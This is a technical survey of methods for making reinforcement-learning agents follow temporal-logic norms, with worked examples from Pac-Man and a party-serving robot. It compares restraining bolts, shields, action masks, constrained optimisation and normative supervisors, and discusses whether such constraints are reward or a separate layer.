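Neufeld and colleagues replaced both the exact computation and the strict ranking in their 2026 paper, because the first stage of the 2025 method would be infeasible for a game as large as Pac-Man. Their new method samples a set of weights, trains agents with them, measures how the agents behave, and uses the results to choose which weights to try next. It judges each set by a score:

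ζ = (average return) / (largest possible return) + Σ bʷ⁽ⁱ⁾ (1 − (average violations of norm i) / (largest possible number))

Here w(i) is the rank of norm i, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms may share a rank. The parameter b controls how strict the ranking is. When b is above some value b₀, which depends on the problem, the policy with the highest score is the one a strict ranking would select. As b approaches 1, all the norms and the task count about equally.

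With b = 10 and two norms of ranks 2 and 1, a one-percentage-point rise in violations of the higher norm counts as much as a ten-percentage-point rise in violations of the lower one. For one pair of norms in Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues compared the best weights in their sample for different values of b. Raising b reduced violations of the higher norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower norm much worse.

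A search is necessary because a weight that seems right in theory may not train well, and agents do not always learn an optimal policy. An agent that always learned one could train with the weight implied by the score ζ, which is a weighted sum of return and violations. The vegan norm is a single norm of rank 1, with at most four violations per game and a largest return of 1,795. With b = 10 and discounting ignored, the score implies a weight of 10 × 1,795 / 4 ≈ 4,490, but the search chose 1,637.

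Neufeld and colleagues also ran the search on the merchant's problem as a check. The search found different weights from the 2025 method, which looks for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same policy with either set.

### Six sets of norms for Pac-Man

The Pac-Man maze has 5 × 18 cells, 55 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. The player gains 10 points for each food pellet and loses 1 for each step. Clearing the maze earns 500 points, while colliding with a ghost loses 500 and ends the game. The maze also has two power pellets, each of which makes the ghosts harmless and edible for a while.

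Neufeld and colleagues combined the norms from the previous section into six sets. Three are vegan, vegetarian (the vegan norm with permission to eat the blue ghost) and hungry (eat a ghost before the score reaches 100). The other three are hungry vegan, where the hungry norm ranks higher; hungry vegetarian, where Pac-Man can follow both norms by eating the blue ghost in time; and hungry penalty vegan, which adds the duty to stand still after eating a ghost.

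The experiments used DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The agents observed 83 features of the game and the automaton states. For each set of norms, a search tried 100 combinations of weights between 50 and 5,000, using whichever algorithm had done better in preliminary tests. Both algorithms then trained with the weights this search found. The results below are averages over 20 trained policies, each tested on 10,000 games. Each cell lists the DQN result first and the PPO result second.

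| Norms | Hungry norm violated (% of games) | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all ghosts counted) | 65 / 73 | 3.71 / 3.64 | 84 / 85 | 1,490 / 1,498 |
| Vegan | – | 0.009 / 0.005 | 93 / 89 | 869 / 839 |
| Vegetarian | – | 0.05 / 0.02 | 90 / 88 | 1,214 / 963 |
| Hungry | 12 / 6 | – | 82 / 83 | 1,438 / 1,441 |
| Hungry vegan | 41 / 4 | 0.09 / 1.03 | 18 / 82 | 44 / 909 |
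| Hungry vegetarian | 17 / 5 | 0.21 / 0.40 | 89 / 86 | 1,223 / 1,194 |
| Hungry penalty vegan | 12 / 3 | 0.86 / 1.10 | 77 / 90 | 856 / 1,030 |

The DQN agent scored about 620 fewer points per game under the vegan norm. It had earned about 740 points per game from eating ghosts, so it made up for part of that loss, mainly by winning more often.

The two algorithms resolved the conflict between the hungry and vegan norms differently. The PPO agent followed the ranking, eating about one ghost per game and rarely missing the deadline. The DQN agent often missed the deadline, ate almost no ghosts, and won only 18% of its games. PPO scores about 104 out of 111 points under the softened ranking with b = 10, and DQN scores about 69.

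Both agents had the same rewards and weights, so the same policies were optimal for both, and the difference must come from learning. The search for these weights had used PPO, which may have put DQN at a disadvantage. When Neufeld and colleagues added the duty to stand still and searched for new weights, again with PPO, the DQN agent's violations of the hungry norm fell to 12%.

The search does not always find the best weights. For the hungry vegetarian norms, another set of weights reduced the DQN agent's violations of the hungry norm from 17% to 8% of games, and the number of forbidden ghosts eaten from 0.21 to 0.05 per game. The agent's score fell only slightly, from 1,223 to 1,182.

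Agents that learned from images of the game instead of ready-made features could follow the vegan, vegetarian and hungry norms, but training failed for the three combinations that include the hungry norm. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and being punished when the score reaches 100, which makes it hard for the agent to connect the two when another norm punishes it for eating ghosts.

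### The remaining violations

An agent can comply perfectly with the vegan norm by avoiding power pellets, since ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man eats a power pellet. Even so, the DQN agent ate about one ghost every 112 games, and the PPO agent about one every 208.

The agents may not have finished learning. But a perfectly trained agent might also accept some violations, because the weight penalizes them without ruling them out. With a weight of 1,637 and a reward of 200 for the ghost, each violation loses the agent a net 1,437 points. At the DQN agent's violation rate, the loss averages about 13 points per game. Winning instead of losing is worth 1,000 points, so if eating power pellets for protection raises the chance of winning by more than 1.3 percentage points, the gain outweighs the loss from occasionally eating a ghost. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

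In either case, the theorem about ordered bolts does not cover these agents. It requires weights that enforce the ranking and a policy that is exactly optimal for those weights, which neither the search nor the neural networks guarantee. The measured rates are reliable estimates for this maze and these randomly moving ghosts, but they set no upper limit on violations elsewhere. For example, cleverer ghosts might lure Pac-Man into situations that rarely arose in training.

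The theorem also doesn't cover violations during training, and a search for weights multiplies these. Neufeld and colleagues trained five policies for each of 100 combinations of weights, or 500 agents for every set of norms. An agent that needs 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a full search can take about 2,500 core-hours. All 500 agents learn about the norms by breaking them. This does no harm in a video game, but a robot would have to do this part of its learning in simulation.

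## Enforcing a formula outside the reward

Designers can use a temporal formula to block actions, cap how often the agent breaks a rule, or correct a trained agent, instead of attaching rewards to the formula. Most of these methods don't require the designer to choose weights, but several require a model of the environment, which the bolt does not.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed placing a component called a shield between the agent and its environment. The designer supplies a formula and an abstraction, which is an automaton describing what can happen after each action. The abstraction can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow everything relevant that can really happen. Software then builds the shield in three steps:

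1. It translates the formula into an automaton with safe and unsafe states.
2. It combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment, which the agent loses if the formula's automaton ever becomes unsafe. Working backwards from the unsafe states, it finds every state from which the environment could force a loss. The remaining states form the winning region.
3. In each state of the winning region, it allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game inside the region.

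Their running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. At 95 litres the tank has not overflowed, but opening the valve could let in 6 more litres before it could close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game for this example has 602 states, and the software built the shield in less than a second.

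A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose an action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The designer can then either punish the agent for the proposal or let it keep the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training. For example, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a shielded agent that never learned to avoid the states its shield kept it out of.

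If the abstraction is correct, the agent never breaks the rule, even at the first step of training. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then lead to a violation. Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield if the agent observes the shield's state, much as a bolt's agent observes the automaton states. In a grid world with bombs, a shielded agent reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded agent penalized heavily for unsafe actions did not.

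*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), stresses that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. For example, if the abstraction used as the model still places the only minor at table 3 after the minor has moved to table 5, the shield will let the robot serve beer at table 5.

Shields usually enforce safety formulas, whose violations always show after finitely many steps. "At most one drink" is a safety formula, and "at least one drink" becomes one only if it has a deadline, since reaching the deadline without a delivery then violates it. But such a shield must enforce its formula whatever the environment does. If guests could block the robot's path all evening, the robot has no strategy that guarantees a delivery, and the software cannot build a shield.

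### Shields with probabilities

A probabilistic shield accepts a small risk instead of planning for the worst case. Könighofer and colleagues show that such a shield can exceed the allowed risk if it assesses each step afresh. In their example, an agent takes four steps, each time choosing either action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take B only once. A shield that assessed each step afresh would allow B every time, because the agent could stick to A afterwards. Taking B four times carries a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

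Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by having the shield keep track of a violation budget. The expected budget after an action, counting a violation as 1, must not exceed the current budget. In the four-step example the budget starts at 0.1. If b is the budget that remains after B when nothing bad happens, the condition is

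0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.1

so b must be 0. Taking B once uses up the whole budget, and from then on the shield allows only A.

Their shields also work when the transition probabilities are unknown. The software uses sampled transitions to estimate a range for each relevant probability that contains the true value with high confidence, then computes the shield for the worst values in those ranges. The shield is strict when samples are few and permits more as the ranges narrow. In their experiments, earlier shields that relied on single estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement. The samples have to come from a simulator or from previous operation, so this shield offers no protection while the first data are being gathered.

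Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle models with billions of states. But *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning research has rarely used shields. It lists modelling among the barriers and offers tools for building shields in grid worlds.

### Masking actions at the party

Action masking also removes actions from the agent's list, but the designer writes the conditions directly. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives each action a formula in pure-past logic, and the agent may take the action only if the formula is true of the trace so far. The method keeps the bolt's separate sensors, so the mask can use fluents that are not among the agent's own features. An earlier workshop paper called such masks *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*.

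For the party robot, only "serve" needs a condition. With O again meaning "at this or an earlier step", the condition for a guest g is

*at_g* ∧ [(*holding_food* ∧ ¬O *served_food_g*) ∨ (*holding_drink* ∧ ¬O *served_drink_g* ∧ (¬*minor_g* ∨ ¬*holding_alcohol*))]

and the robot may serve if this is true for some guest. Suppose that one adult has had a drink and nobody has had anything else:

| Robot's situation | May it serve? |
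|---|---|
| At this guest's table with a cola | No |
| At this guest's table with a snack | Yes |
| At another guest's table with a cola | Yes |
| At a minor's table with a beer | No |

The robot can still move and pick up items in all four situations, so the mask enforces "at most one drink" but not the "at least one" that "exactly one drink" also requires. The mask blocks the three-state automaton's move from "one" to "two or more", but lets it stay in "none". A robot that drives around the room all evening takes only permitted actions and still breaks the rule. The designer could remove every action except "serve" once the robot is at the table with a drink, but getting it there would require working out which movements lead to the bar and back.

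In the experiment by Varricchione and colleagues, the robot's incentive to serve was its ordinary reward for deliveries. They compared a masked robot with one that had a restraining bolt, using the training settings of the 2019 bolt experiments and ten runs of 4,000 episodes. The masked robot was quicker to learn to complete its deliveries, partly because it had fewer actions to try. The robot with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, whereas the mask made violations impossible.

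A mask also helps when the guests' ages are hidden. In the earlier example where half the guests are minors, the robot with a bolt could avoid violations only by serving everyone juice. With a mask, alcohol is unavailable when the guest is a minor, so the robot can serve alcohol to adults and juice to minors. But the list of permitted actions then reveals the guest's age. In the optimality theorem of Varricchione and colleagues, the learner has even more information, because its state includes the truth value of every subformula, and therefore of every fluent in the formulas. Their theorem avoids the gap in the bolt theorem if those fluents include all the hidden ones that affect the future.

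Varricchione and colleagues prove that for every shield there is a mask that permits the same actions, provided the mask can read the state of the shield's abstraction. However, the mask's designer has to do planning that the shield's software does automatically. For example, their mask for the water tank allows the valve to open only if the level is at most 93 litres, a limit the designer has to know in advance. A mask takes much less computation to build, because it only adds one true-or-false feature per subformula to the agent's state, while constructing a shield can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

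Their theorem assumes that at least one action is always available. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to verify in advance that a shield with memory will always have a safe action available.

### Enforcing the first drink

Restricting actions can also enforce the "at least one" half of "exactly one drink", given a deadline and some knowledge of the environment. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this for formulas with a time limit. The method uses limited knowledge of which transitions are sufficiently likely to compute a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula in the time left. During learning, it allows only actions that keep this bound above a chosen threshold.

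Suppose that fetching and delivering a drink takes ten successful moves and each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.9. With 13 steps left, the robot can finish in time with probability 0.97. With 12 steps left, this drops to 0.89. If the hosts require 0.95, the robot may take any action until 13 steps remain and must then start the delivery.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce similar requirements on robots with continuous movements throughout learning. These requirements include periodic recharging and timed visits to moving targets.

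### A budget for violations

In a constrained MDP, the agent must maximise a task reward while keeping a separate expected cost within a budget d. For temporal rules, the cost can be 1 for each violation. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states the LTLf version as maximising reward subject to satisfying the formula with probability at least 1 − δ. As with bolts, the cost depends on history, so *ILCL* (2025) pairs the environment state with the state of the formula's DFA.

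The usual solution is Lagrangian. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the cost, and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ as the agent learns:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

Here C is the measured cost and α is a step size. The multiplier λ rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it. At any fixed λ, the agent has the same reward as under a normative bolt with weight λ. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of violations, and the algorithm searches for the weight.

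However, some budgets have no corresponding weight. Suppose a guest asks for a drink during the speech every evening. Serving it earns 1 and counts as one violation of the rule about staying by the wall, and the hosts tolerate a violation on one evening in four. The best policy serves on a quarter of the evenings. With a fixed weight below 1, the robot always serves. Above 1 it never does, and at exactly 1 every policy scores the same.

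A multiplier that keeps changing can produce the right behaviour. With α = 0.1, λ rises by 0.075 after each evening the robot serves and falls by 0.025 after each evening it does not. Once λ has reached about 1, the robot serves on one evening in four. This works only while the updates continue, because no fixed value of λ specifies the policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such problems exist and solve them by adding the multipliers to the agent's state and continuing to update them during execution.

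The agent can exceed its budget at any time during training. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the method ensures safety only once it has converged, and calls choosing and adjusting λ the key challenge. If the agent rarely satisfies the formula while exploring, λ can grow large before the agent learns to comply. This happened in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022), where 300,000 steps of pre-training gave the agent enough successful experience to learn faster.

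*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Lagrangian method consistently reduces safety violations, but its results for a robot moving between coloured zones do not support this. The robot hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7% under two versions of the method, against 3.7% under plain PPO, and all three figures are within the spread of the three training runs. Wall hits are also a poor measure of compliance, because the environment penalised them separately from violations of the temporal rules.

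A penalty can also replace a hard limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) records the accumulated cost in the state and penalises the agent for exceeding the limit. An infinite penalty is equivalent to requiring that no run exceed the limit, while a large enough finite penalty ensures that every optimal policy keeps the expected cost within it. Infinite penalties are awkward to analyse, so *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses finite, bounded penalties to prove bounds on lost reward and constraint violations during learning.

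### Supervisors and policy fixes

A normative supervisor runs a logical reasoner before every action. The one in Neufeld (2022), *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, needs a labelling function but no model of the environment. Its reasoner uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another, and can also apply definitions such as "serving cider counts as serving alcohol". The supervisor removes the actions that break a norm. If every action breaks one, it leaves those that violate the norms least.

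A supervisor can also let the agent act freely during training and punish it for choosing an action outside the permitted list, which makes it similar to a bolt. Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), in *Normative Narrator*, describe a new version with both modes, which can also explain its decisions. They tested it on a simulated taxi that had to deliver passengers but head for safety in a hurricane:

| Measure over 100 episodes | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
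|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Average violations of "be in a safe place" | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Average violations of "if not there, head towards it" | 6.97 | 0 |

The supervisor could eliminate wrong-direction violations because choosing the right direction takes a single action. It does not plan the whole journey needed to reach a safe place. The taxi delivered fewer passengers because it sometimes waited in a safe place until the episode timed out.

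Policy fixes do look ahead. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, designed them for norms that appear after training, such as a new rule about how fast a self-driving car may overtake cyclists. A policy fix changes the trained policy to minimise the worst-case total penalty for future violations. If several changes do equally well, it picks the one closest to the agent's learned preferences. A variant subtracts the penalties from the expected reward, so a valuable enough goal can justify a violation.

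Computing a complete fix is too slow for real-time use, so Adam and Eiter's software plans only the next k steps and can plan again after each one. It needs a model of how actions change the world. In one example, an agent crosses a garden and must not tread on plants or frogs. A strict two-step plan keeps the agent off the plants. It also protects the frogs, which can move in any direction, but the agent may then never reach its target. Adam and Eiter present the method as a stopgap until the agent can be retrained. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (2025) covers teaching norms on the fly to agents that use neural networks.

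Other work builds norms into the learning algorithm. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) changes the policy improvement step so that the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the norms.

### Five points of comparison

| Method | Model needed | Behaviour during training | Guarantee afterwards | Formulas | If the formula cannot be satisfied |
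|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt | None | Violations occur | Only for optimal policies with suitable weights | All of LTLf and LDLf | The agent takes the best return available |
| Shield | Abstraction, probabilities or samples | No violations, or a limited risk | The same, while the shield stays on | Mainly safety formulas | No shield exists |
| Pure-past mask | None, but the designer must know which actions are safe | No forbidden actions | The same, while the mask stays on | Past conditions on single actions | The agent may have no action left |
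| Constrained optimisation | None | Violations occur | Expected violations within budget, if learning converges | Any formula with a suitable automaton | The multiplier keeps rising |
| Normative supervisor | Labelling function | Fewest immediate violations, or punishment | Fewest immediate violations, if it still filters actions | Norms with exceptions, definitions and duties after a breach | It permits the least bad actions |
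| Policy fix | Effects of actions | Plays no part | Lowest worst-case penalty over the next k steps | Norms that apply at every step | It minimises the penalty |

The last column matters when a guest asks for water during a speech and the kitchen will close before the speech ends. The robot must either leave the wall or miss the deadline. If the formula requires it to stay at the wall and meet the deadline, the software cannot build a shield, and Könighofer and colleagues advise relaxing the requirements. A mask that forbids leaving the wall and, while a request is outstanding, forbids staying there leaves the robot with no permitted action. With a budget of zero for both violations, a Lagrangian learner alternates between leaving the wall and missing the deadline as first one multiplier rises and then the other.

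A supervisor keeps the robot at the wall, because leaving breaks a norm immediately, while missing the deadline does not count as a violation until the kitchen closes. A policy fix that plans as far as closing time compares the two penalties and picks the smaller. A robot with a restraining bolt also counts its task reward. With the weights computed earlier, it loses 1.2 if it misses the deadline or 2.1 if it spends one step away from the wall, but it earns 1 for serving the water. An optimally trained robot therefore serves the water, for a net loss of 1.1 instead of 1.2.

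## Are these constraints more reward, or a separate layer?

A robot with a restraining bolt adds the hosts' rewards and penalties to its task reward and acts on the sum, whereas a shield or a mask blocks an action no matter how much that action would earn. This makes a bolt look like more reward. But the hosts state their rules in formulas that do not mention reward, which makes the bolt look like something separate. The disagreement involves three questions:

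1. Is the combined problem still one of maximising a single numerical reward?
2. Does someone write and own the constraint separately from the task?
3. Does the constraint hold when the task reward favours breaking it?

A speeding fine resembles a separate layer in some ways and part of the reward in another. Legislators set the speed limit without knowing where each driver is going, and a court can decide whether a driver broke it without asking what the driver gained. But the fine affects the driver only as a cost, and a driver in enough of a hurry will accept it.

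### The argument that a bolt is more reward

The argument has three premises:

1. A bolt affects the agent only by adding to its reward and to its state.
2. An ordinary MDP with these additions built in has the same optimal policies.
3. Anything that an ordinary MDP can replace in this way is not a new kind of thing.

Restraining bolts do work through the agent's reward and state. De Giacomo and colleagues treat the agent as a black box, and their bolt neither blocks its actions nor changes its learning algorithm. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues described the technique as "essentially non-Markovian reward shaping". They use "reward shaping" for any change to the reward that guides learning or alters behaviour, not only for potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

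The premise about an ordinary MDP is too strong, because the theorem behind it can fail when hidden fluents help predict what comes next. In the example with two doors, a robot that remembers which door the guest used earns 4.5 on average, while the best policy for the smaller MDP earns only 4. But that robot is still maximising one expected sum of rewards, so the argument needs only the weaker premise that some decision problem with a single reward has the same optimal policies. The weaker premise holds for every bolt with fixed weights, because De Giacomo and colleagues define a solution as a policy that maximises the expected cumulative reward.

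### What the automaton state adds to a reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which goals a reward can represent. They start from preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and prove that five axioms hold if and only if some per-step reward, with a discount factor that may vary between steps, represents those preferences. They extend the result to a designer who observes more than the agent and supplies the reward from outside, as a bolt's designer does.

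One of their axioms matters especially for temporal rules. Let u(h) be the value of a history h, and suppose the same step t comes before either of two histories, A and B. The axiom implies that

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference or remove it, but cannot reverse it. The rule "exactly one drink" does reverse it. Let t be a delivery, A a history with one delivery and B a history with none. On its own, A is better than B. After t, A brings the total to two drinks and B leaves it at one, so B is better. No reward that depends only on the latest delivery can represent this preference.

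Also recording the automaton state at each step solves the problem. If the delivery that leaves state "none" earns +1 and the delivery that leaves state "one" earns −1, the evening's total reward is 1 if the guest gets exactly one drink and 0 otherwise.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a related limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In one of their examples, an agent has the same two actions in each of two states and must use a different action in each. The party robot, for example, could have to bring olives to one table and crisps to the other, with either table getting the olives. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then olives and crisps are both optimal at each table, so bringing olives to both tables is optimal too. An automaton that records what the first table received removes this difficulty as well.

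These results show the limits of rewards that depend only on the latest step and the agent's original state. A bolt extends that state, so the results do not show that a bolt is something other than reward.

### Equal optima and strict priority

The argument's remaining premise is that two problems are the same if they have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why this standard is too weak. For any policy that assigns one action to each state, some reward makes that policy optimal, so even a robot that follows a fixed program and learns nothing would count as "just reward".

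Skalse and Abate instead require a reward to rank all policies correctly, from best to worst. They require this because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

A bolt with fixed weights passes this stricter test. Its rewards define the order of the policies, so the equivalent reward problem gives each policy the same return as it has under the bolt. The objection applies to ordered bolts, which start from a ranking of norms and compute weights from it. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce an objective built from several rewards only if that objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of them, which is true of a strict ranking only in degenerate cases.

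The earlier example of a request during a speech shows the difference. Meeting the deadline for serving water ranks above staying by the wall, and the task reward comes last. Suppose the deadline has a weight of 10 and each step away from the wall a weight of 2.1:

| Policy | Average deadlines missed | Average steps away from the wall | Place in the strict ranking | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
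| Serve only the water | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| Serve the water and the cocktail | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Serve only the water on 99 evenings in 100, otherwise stay by the wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3 | −1.189 |
| Stay by the wall | 1 | 0 | 4 | −10 |

The ranking and the weighted sum put the same policy first but order the next two differently. The ranking places a robot that never misses the deadline above one that misses it on one evening in 100, and the weighted sum reverses them. Raising the deadline's weight to 100 corrects this case, but the weighted sum still gives the wrong order when the second robot misses the deadline on one evening in 1,000. For any finite weight, some small enough failure rate produces the wrong order.

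The theorem about ordered bolts does not cover such imperfect policies. If training stops early, one agent may score higher than another even though it breaks the more important norm more often.

Strict priority therefore needs more than a single reward, but it can still be expressed as a reward made of two numbers. Shakerinava and colleagues give an unacceptable outcome the value (−1, 0) and a safe outcome the value (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. The agent compares the averages of the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. With discounting, a finite problem of this kind still has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, as an ordinary MDP does.

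Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The computed weights of an ordered bolt are an example, but another environment may need different weights. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Limits on average and limits per evening

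A budget for violations is less like reward than a ranking is. Leaving the wall earns the robot 1, but the earlier budget allows it on at most one evening in four on average. Always leaving exceeds the budget, so never leaving is better. Now suppose the robot must stay by the wall on three evenings in four, and the hosts choose only what it does on the fourth. Leaving on the fourth evening is better than staying, because it earns 1 and keeps within the budget.

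The preference reversed only because the same alternative was mixed into both options, which violates independence, a standard axiom of utility theory. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that their account of reward does not cover constrained MDPs. A bolt with fixed weights never produces such a reversal, so it cannot represent this budget.

A fixed penalty per step cannot always replace a limit that applies to each evening separately. Suppose serving one guest takes the robot away from the wall for one step and earns 1, while serving two takes two steps and earns 3. The hosts allow the robot at most one step away per evening, so it should serve one guest. With a penalty of r for each step away, the returns are 0 for staying, 1 − r for serving one guest and 3 − 2r for serving two. Serving one guest is best only if r is both below 1 and above 2, which is impossible.

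*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes the general problem. When the trade-off curve is non-convex at the chosen limit, no fixed weighted sum leads to the best solution within that limit.

A bolt's designer can also change the formula. If *away* is true at each step the robot spends away from the wall, the violation specification ◇(*away* ∧ ○◇*away*) becomes true only when the robot spends a second step away. With a single penalty of r for this violation, the returns become 0, 1 and 3 − r, so any r above 2 makes serving one guest the best choice. The automaton counts the steps away, which a per-step penalty cannot do. It cannot do the same for "one evening in four", because each episode starts a new trace.

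### The argument that a bolt is a separate layer

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Someone other than the agent's designer can write the bolt, using fluents that the agent does not perceive.
2. One bolt can serve several agents.
3. Anyone who has the trace can check whether the formula is true without looking at the reward.

De Giacomo and colleagues describe the bolt as made by an authority that imposes rules on the agent, and they assume that independent parties choose the agent's features and the bolt's features. In their experiments, they used the same Breakout bolt to train two agents with different sets of actions.

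Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to perform a task. They separate the question of what the task is from the question of how Alice conveys it to Bob, and they treat reward as an answer to the second. Alice may know far more about the task than Bob can perceive or represent. At the party, the formula specifies what the hosts want, and the bolt's rewards and automaton states convey it to the robot.

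Separate authorship and reuse do not prove that the constraints are a separate layer, because ordinary rewards can have both. The makers of Breakout wrote its scoring rules without any particular learning agent in mind, and the same score can train many agents.

The formula can also be checked separately from the reward, which is stronger evidence that the constraint is a separate layer. Suppose each delivery earns 1 and the bolt adds 2 at the end of the evening if the guest has had exactly one drink. A robot that delivers one drink earns 1 + 2 = 3, and a robot that delivers three also earns 3. Their returns are the same, but the automaton still distinguishes the robot that kept the rule from the one that broke it. The hosts could also raise the bolt's reward from 2 to 200 without changing the verdict on any past evening. The check depends on correct labels, however, and Neufeld and colleagues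 warn that faulty ones can lead to missed or unwarranted punishments.

### What the authors do and do not guarantee

The rewards attached to the formulas are less independent than the formulas, because the size of each reward has to suit the scale of the task reward and, where fluents are hidden, how common those fluents are.

De Giacomo and colleagues write that, with enough training, the learned policy will in general satisfy the bolt's specifications. In their conclusions, however, they do not guarantee that the agent will satisfy them during or after training, remarking that "You can't teach pigs to fly". A bolt can use any fluents and formulas, so it may require something the agent cannot do.

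The cautious version is correct, even for rules that the agent can follow. Unlimited training can at best produce an optimal policy for the given rewards. If the bolt's reward in the hidden-age example is only 1, that policy is to serve everyone alcohol.

To verify in advance that a policy will satisfy the formula, a designer needs a model of how the agent's actions affect the fluents. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest building one and applying model checking, a standard technique for verifying systems against temporal formulas. But one of the main attractions of their training method is that it doesn't need such a model. Without one, the hosts can still use the automaton to check whether an evening satisfied the formula after it ends, but they have no proof that the next one will.

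Both arguments are therefore partly right. The formula is a separate specification with its own authors and test of success, but the bolt's influence on a learning agent depends on reward. Four changes to the party robot's situation show how this works.

### Doubling the task reward

Suppose that in the hidden-age example, with half the guests minors, the bolt pays 3 if no minor has received alcohol. The owner of the robot then doubles the task reward for serving alcohol from 1 to 2:

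| Task reward for alcohol | Average return from alcohol | Return from juice | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 | 3 | Juice |
| 2 | 2 + 3/2 = 3.5 | 3 | Alcohol |

After retraining with the doubled reward, the robot switches from juice to alcohol and breaks the hosts' rule about minors with half of its guests, even though the formula, its automaton and the bolt's reward are unchanged. The owner may not know that the rule exists.

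If the bolt's reward also doubles, to 6, the robot chooses juice again, because its choice depends only on the ratio between the two rewards. Likewise, in the first merchant example, where γ = 0.9, if all the task rewards double, the penalty for taking wood must exceed about 206 instead of about 103.

When the task reward doubles, an ordered bolt's ranking stays the same, but the designer has to recompute the weights. A learner that compares objectives strictly in order of priority, instead of summing them, would need no adjustment. A mask wouldn't either, because it makes alcohol unavailable when the guest is a minor.

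By this test, a constraint in a bolt with fixed weights holds only as long as its weight exceeds what the agent can gain by breaking it.

### Swapping the bolt after training

Suppose the robot has learned to serve exactly one drink, and after training the hosts replace its bolt with one for "exactly one snack". Both automata have the states "none", "one" and "two or more", so the robot receives the same kind of signal as before. It has learned to fetch and deliver a drink whenever the state is "none". The new automaton ignores drinks and stays in "none", so the robot keeps delivering drinks until the party ends.

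The hosts can use the new formula to judge an evening immediately, and its automaton correctly rejects one on which the guest received ten drinks and no snack. But they have to retrain the robot before the formula changes its behaviour. A new mask takes effect at the robot's next action, although it could only prevent a second snack and would not make the robot deliver the first.

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues wrote that a weakness of ordinary normative bolts is that the agent must be retrained when norms change. Ordered bolts avoid some of this retraining, but only for norms that were present in training, because the agent has no Q-function for a norm it never trained with.

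The hosts can replace the formula by editing one line and letting software build the new automaton and rewards, but the robot's existing policy still reflects the old rule.

### Cutting the automaton signal

Suppose the bolt still rewards the robot at the end of the evening for delivering exactly one drink, but no longer sends it the automaton state. The robot has ten opportunities to deliver a drink, and its own state is identical each time. A deterministic policy based on that state will therefore deliver either ten drinks or none, and both break the rule.

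A robot that chooses at random does somewhat better. If it delivers with probability p at each opportunity, the probability of exactly one delivery is

10p(1 − p)⁹

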